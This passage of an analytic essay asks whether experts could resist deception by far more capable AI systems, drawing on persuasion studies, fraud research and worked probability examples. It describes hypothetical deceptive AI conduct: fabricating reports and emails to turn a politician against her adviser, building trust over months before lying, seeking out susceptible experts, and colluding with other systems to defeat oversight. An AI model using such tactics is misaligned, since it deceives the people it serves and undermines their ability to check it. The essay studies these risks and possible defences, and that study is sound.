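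The cases also cannot show whether experts are harder to mislead than other people, because that would require comparing experts and lay people who had received the same false claim. The experiments on radiologists come closest, since every reader saw the same images, but they compare experienced readers with less experienced colleagues, not with the public. A single case can still disprove a general claim, such as that no experienced lawyer would cite a court decision without reading it, and show which check would have exposed the falsehood.

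### When expertise protected people

Expertise protected people when they could check the claim themselves in the time they had, and did so. These conditions explain the results better than seniority does. Professional educators applauded Dr Fox's nonsense about a subject outside their fields, while very experienced radiologists ignored false markings they could inspect.

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and people with more confidence in their own judgement were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice, though only a few studies had examined this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to a machine more when its output was harder to check independently.

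Domain expertise saves time as well as supplying knowledge. Suppose a reviewer has an hour to check a report with 30 claims, one of them false, and each claim takes five minutes to look up. She can check 12, so she has a 40 per cent chance of finding the false one. A specialist who can judge 20 of the claims on sight needs only 50 minutes to look up the other ten, so she will find the false one wherever it is. If the report had 90 claims and the specialist could judge 60 on sight, she would have time to look up only 12 of the remaining 30, and would miss the false claim one time in five. A persuader can therefore weaken an expert's protection by producing claims faster, even if it knows no more than she does.

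Professionals can also assess a case correctly and still follow a wrong AI estimate when they choose the treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents, doctors still training in breast imaging, with AI estimates of cancer risk that were sometimes wrong. In 19 per cent of the cases that residents put in the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI.

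## Arguments about experts and far more capable systems

Nobody has yet tested whether an AI system that knows far more than an expert and has been told to mislead could talk the expert into a serious mistake. People who predict the answer have to extrapolate from weaker systems, human persuaders and fraud.

### The case that experts would give in

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Altman added that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. Fox News noted that he did not explain what they might be.

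"Superhuman persuasion" can mean that a system persuades more people than skilled humans do under the same conditions. The prediction has arguably come true in that sense for text conversations between strangers. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reported the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues under the heading "Superpersuasion". The phrase can also mean that a system could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and an average shift of 13 points out of 100 falls far short of that.

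Altman's post gave no argument, but people on internet forums have supplied several. Some argue that if fraudsters can talk people into sending their savings to an imaginary lover, a far more capable system could get people to do nearly anything. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a forum post, cites people who have wrecked their lives after long exchanges with chatbots. It says these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that smarter models will affect others too.

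Put together, the case runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems change people's views more than skilled humans do in short text conversations. (Observed, with strangers and low stakes.)
2. Human fraudsters talk people into ruinous payments, and some of the victims are professionals. (Observed, but only where the fraud worked.)
3. Future systems will know more than experts in the experts' own fields, and will make claims faster than experts can check them. (Observed in places, such as GPT-5's lead over kidney specialists on difficult cases. Extrapolated to most other fields.)
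4. Persuasiveness will rise with these abilities until it far exceeds any human's. (Extrapolated, from gains that have so far been modest.)
5. Experts' knowledge, colleagues and records will not protect them. (Extrapolated. In experiments, expertise did protect people from claims they could check.)

Someone can accept everything observed here and still reject the conclusion, because it depends on the predictions about persuasiveness and about experts' defences.

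Another forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes how an AI could persuade someone without extraordinary eloquence. In its example, an AI system that has long given a busy politician good advice falsely tells her that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences. She also sees a think tank report criticising his record, which an AI fabricated, and angry constituent emails, some of which an AI wrote. When she asks her AI system for evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest counterarguments available. All six of the sources that agree with one another trace back to the same AI.

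The post claims only that a system could convince her of something slightly outside what she would normally consider, not that it could convince her that 1 + 1 = 3. It also assumes, without argument, that the AI is trying hard to deceive her.

### Attention, settled views and vigilance

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill.

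Researchers who measured large effects have listed similar barriers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found long, fact-filled conversations most effective, but questions whether many people would sit through them outside a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues add that platforms control who can message whom, and may tighten those controls as AI improves. People might also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-written, but Hackenburg and colleagues call the evidence for this weak, because labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests that AI-written arguments for opposing sides might cancel out.

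These barriers matter most to a campaign that has to reach strangers. An official who consults an AI assistant all day already gives it her attention, and her employer has already let it past the access controls. People also make many professional decisions without a settled view beforehand. An engineer may have firm opinions on nuclear power but none on whether a particular supplier's test report is sound. There is also nobody to argue against the assistant's advice unless the organisation arranges for it.

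Those who follow Mercier on epistemic vigilance have a different reason for doubt. They argue that people seldom act on claims they have no good grounds to believe. Levy (2025) collects evidence for this in *Betting on Scams*. In one American survey, 4 per cent of people reported gargling or drinking household cleaners to ward off Covid. A later study that screened out careless and joking answers found nobody who credibly reported swallowing them on purpose for that reason. Millions of people said they believed that senior Democrats ran a child abuse ring from a Washington pizza restaurant, but only two or three acted on it. On this view, people can profess a belief without risking much, but they take more care over what is true when they have something to lose, so an expert should be most careful when making a serious decision.

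But a capable deceiver would avoid bizarre claims. Levy himself is not puzzled that people fall for frauds that offer credible evidence, such as a forged email from a buyer's solicitor with new bank details, and he thinks some con artists build fronts that would deceive even the wariest people. Evidence that people are vigilant therefore gives much more reason to expect experts to reject an absurd request than to notice a false number in a plausible report. The sceptics' best answer is that plausible claims about important matters can usually be checked against other evidence, and that experts work in organisations that can do the checking.

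### What fraud shows about a particular person

Fraud shows that strangers can talk some people into disastrous acts, but not that they could do so with a person chosen in advance. Well under one in a thousand older Americans reported losing more than $100,000 to fraud in 2025, and the fraudsters did not need any particular person to fall for it. Herley showed why a fraudster's profit depends on finding the few people who will pay.

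Suppose a fraudster approaches a million people and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, lose their savings. Someone who needs a particular official to give in has only one target, so the same pitch would have a one in 10,000 chance of success. If months of research into her made the pitch 100 times as effective, it would still fail 99 times in 100.

The official also has protections that most fraud victims lack. Fraudsters hurry people and tell them to keep the matter secret, but an official usually has days or weeks to decide, records to check the claim against, and colleagues who must see the decision. Few engineers can switch off a power station without anyone else noticing, whereas a retired man can send his savings abroad by himself.

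These protections work only if people use them, and in the Madoff case trained investigators went for years without making one decisive check. An AI system may also put far more effort into a particular target than human fraudsters, who have to ration their time. A cheap system could work on one person for a year.

Levy also doubts that victims of the wildest frauds really believe them, which weakens the argument from fraud. He describes Eve, who met "Michael", supposedly a soldier in South Sudan, on a dating app. Michael sent her a picture of a box of gold bars and asked for £5,000 to ship it to England. She did not pay, but did send smaller amounts. When he later asked for £2,000 to travel to her, she sent £1,200. Levy suggests that people like Eve are betting on an attractive fantasy that they think is probably false, much as people buy lottery tickets.

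If he is right, large payments don't prove that fraudsters can make people believe anything. But a persuader who wants someone to act may not need to be believed, and experts also bet on claims they doubt, usually out of caution. An engineer who thinks a warning of a dangerous fault has a 5 per cent chance of being true may be right to shut the plant down. A deceiver could exploit that caution with a false warning, without convincing her that the fault exists.

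### One expert out of a hundred

An AI may not need to persuade any particular expert. *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that an AI seeking power could cultivate several human allies and concentrate on those who made progress. It would then be looking for susceptible experts, much as fraudsters look for susceptible people.

Suppose that 100 experts can each take some dangerous step alone, such as releasing a file that should stay secret, and that each independently has a 2 per cent chance of giving in to a persuader. The chance that all 100 refuse is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13 per cent. The chance that at least one gives in is therefore

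1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

Now suppose that the experts work in 50 fixed pairs, and that both members must agree. A given pair gives in with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500, and the chance that at least one pair does is

1 − (1 − 0.02²)⁵⁰ ≈ 2 per cent.

The pairs have to be fixed in advance. If any two of the 100 experts could authorise the step together, the persuader would need only two susceptible people in the group, and the chance that the group includes at least two is about 60 per cent.

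Both calculations assume that one expert's response tells us nothing about another's. That fails if all of them hear the same argument, because an argument with a flaw that one specialist misses is likely to get past others with the same training. In each row of this table, an individual expert has a 2 per cent chance of giving in:

| How the experts respond | One expert is enough | A fixed pair must agree |
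|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 87% | 2% |
| One argument in ten persuades each expert with 20% probability, and the rest persuade nobody | 10% | 9% |
| One argument in fifty persuades everybody, and the rest persuade nobody | 2% | 2% |

When experts share the same weaknesses, a single argument is much less likely to convince any of them, but requiring a second expert's signature also adds much less protection. In the last row it adds none, since whatever convinces one member of a pair convinces the other. In the middle row, a persuader who could try ten fresh arguments would succeed 65 per cent of the time if convincing one expert were enough, and 60 per cent of the time if both members of a pair had to be convinced.

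Consulting the same AI has a similar effect. If two officials must both approve a payment, and each asks the same system whether the invoice is genuine, one false answer can lead both to approve it. Altman described a similar risk on a much larger scale in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler. He worries that a model the whole world talks to might subtly convince everyone of something without anybody intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. He may be right about his students, but they also hear from other professors, so their resistance may not carry over to a model that everyone consults.

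A group in which anyone can act alone is at risk even without a deceiver. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want the common good but judge for themselves whether to take a step that affects everyone. The group will take the step more often than it should, because one person who overestimates the benefits is enough. A forum reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that people who behave this way are irrational. An expert who hears a compelling case for a drastic act could ask why none of her 99 colleagues has acted on it. This helps only if she knows that they have heard it too, which she may not if a persuader approaches her in private.

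Colleagues can also warn one another. *Slightly super persuasion will do* cites a friend of its author, who thinks that society, unlike software, adapts to an attack and pushes back. Suppose the persuader approaches the 100 independent experts one at a time, and each refusal has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a report that puts everyone on guard. Each approach then has a 2 per cent chance of success and a 4.9 per cent chance (0.98 × 5) of exposure. The overall chance of success falls from 87 per cent to 2/(2 + 4.9), or about 29 per cent. Easy reporting would therefore protect this group a good deal, even if it made no individual harder to persuade.

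All the percentages for individual experts here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The argument that one susceptible expert is enough is still strong wherever one person can do irreversible harm alone, but it is much weaker where acting requires several people who check the facts separately.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Almost everyone thinks persuasion has some limit, but people disagree about whether that limit is close to what the best human persuaders achieve or far above it.

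*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* cites theories of communication that propose hard psychological limits on persuasion, though its researchers expect AI to become more persuasive in the near future. One commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that the human mind may already be highly optimised for persuasion, but not for mathematics, because persuading others has helped people to reproduce for a very long time. The commenter therefore guesses that AI will surpass humans in mathematics long before it does so in persuasion, but thinks the persuasiveness of existing models suggests that this may be wrong.

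Evolution also could not produce a speaker who remembers every published study or writes hundreds of words a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters. There could be a ceiling on how persuasive anyone can be in a few short messages, or the models of 2026 could simply have happened to match the debaters under those limits. Only tests of stronger models under the same restrictions could distinguish these explanations.

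A system could become more persuasive than any human without discovering any new weakness in people. If ten salespeople with different styles each won over a different 5 per cent of customers, a system that could imitate all ten and always pick the right style would win over half. In the experiments so far, tailoring arguments to the individual has added less than one percentage point to their effect. But those systems had little information about each person, and a system that had worked with someone for years would have far more information about what convinces them.

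The cap on convictions in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model also limits how often anyone can persuade a careful listener. If an official thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an extraordinary request is justified, and will act only if she is 90 per cent sure, no persuader, however capable, can succeed more than 0.01/0.9 of the time, or one time in 90. But this limit holds only if she understands how the persuader selected its evidence, which she could hardly do with a system that knows her field much better than she does.

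The upper limit on persuasion may also matter less than how much persuasion the deceiver needs. In the forum post, the deceiver only has to make the politician distrust one adviser.

### Trust earned over months

Trials between strangers don't measure the effect of relationships. Hackenburg and colleagues note that relationships can make messages unusually effective. AI systems can also build relationships with people, and *Risks from AI persuasion* identifies long-term use of AI companions and assistants as a new opportunity for manipulation. Altman told Cowen that users had consistently named ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company, even when it made more errors than it does now.

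An adviser that people talk to only once has to persuade them by what it says. After months of good advice, much of its persuasiveness comes from its record, and people may not examine what it says at all. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, confident students were much easier to mislead after four answers they knew to be right than after four they knew to be wrong.

Trusting a good record is reasonable, but the record answers only one of the questions that matter. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her AI adviser is honest and competent, a 9 per cent chance that it is honest but often wrong, and a 1 per cent chance that it is deceptive and will behave exactly like a competent adviser until a lie is worthwhile. A competent adviser is right 95 per cent of the time and a poor one 60 per cent. Bayes's rule gives her these probabilities after 20 right answers in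 a row:

| Kind of adviser | Before | After 20 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 90% | 98.9% |
| Honest but often wrong | 9% | 0.001% |
| Deceptive but patient | 1% | 1.1% |

She has good reason to stop worrying about incompetence, but no reason to worry less about deception. In practice, people may well not distinguish between these concerns.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* adds that users will have strong incentives not to check what an AI tells them. An official who verifies everything her assistant says will work more slowly than rivals who don't, and will usually find that it was right. Checking a random 5 per cent of its claims would take less time, but would catch a single lie only one time in 20. She would do better to check the few decisions that could cause serious harm, using people and records that the assistant doesn't control.

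A deceiver who has to lie repeatedly also becomes more likely to be caught over time. If an assistant told one lie a week, and each had a 2 per cent chance of being discovered, the chance of at least one discovery within a year would be about 65 per cent. A patient deceiver would therefore lie rarely, which would limit what it could achieve unless it needed to influence only one decision. But discovery might not end users' trust, since, according to the post, some would dismiss an exposed lie as one of the mistakes these systems make.

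The post proposes defences such as having AI systems with conflicting goals expose one another's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that copies of one system could use to coordinate. It doubts that these would be enough, since the systems might collude, or users might not know which to believe. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, another forum post, doubts that an AI could easily or reliably get its way by manipulating people. It says other defences deserve more effort, but calls for more research on the long-term influence of AI companions. A useful study would give professionals an assistant for several months, with their consent to occasional deception, and compare how many catch a planted falsehood in the first week and in the last.
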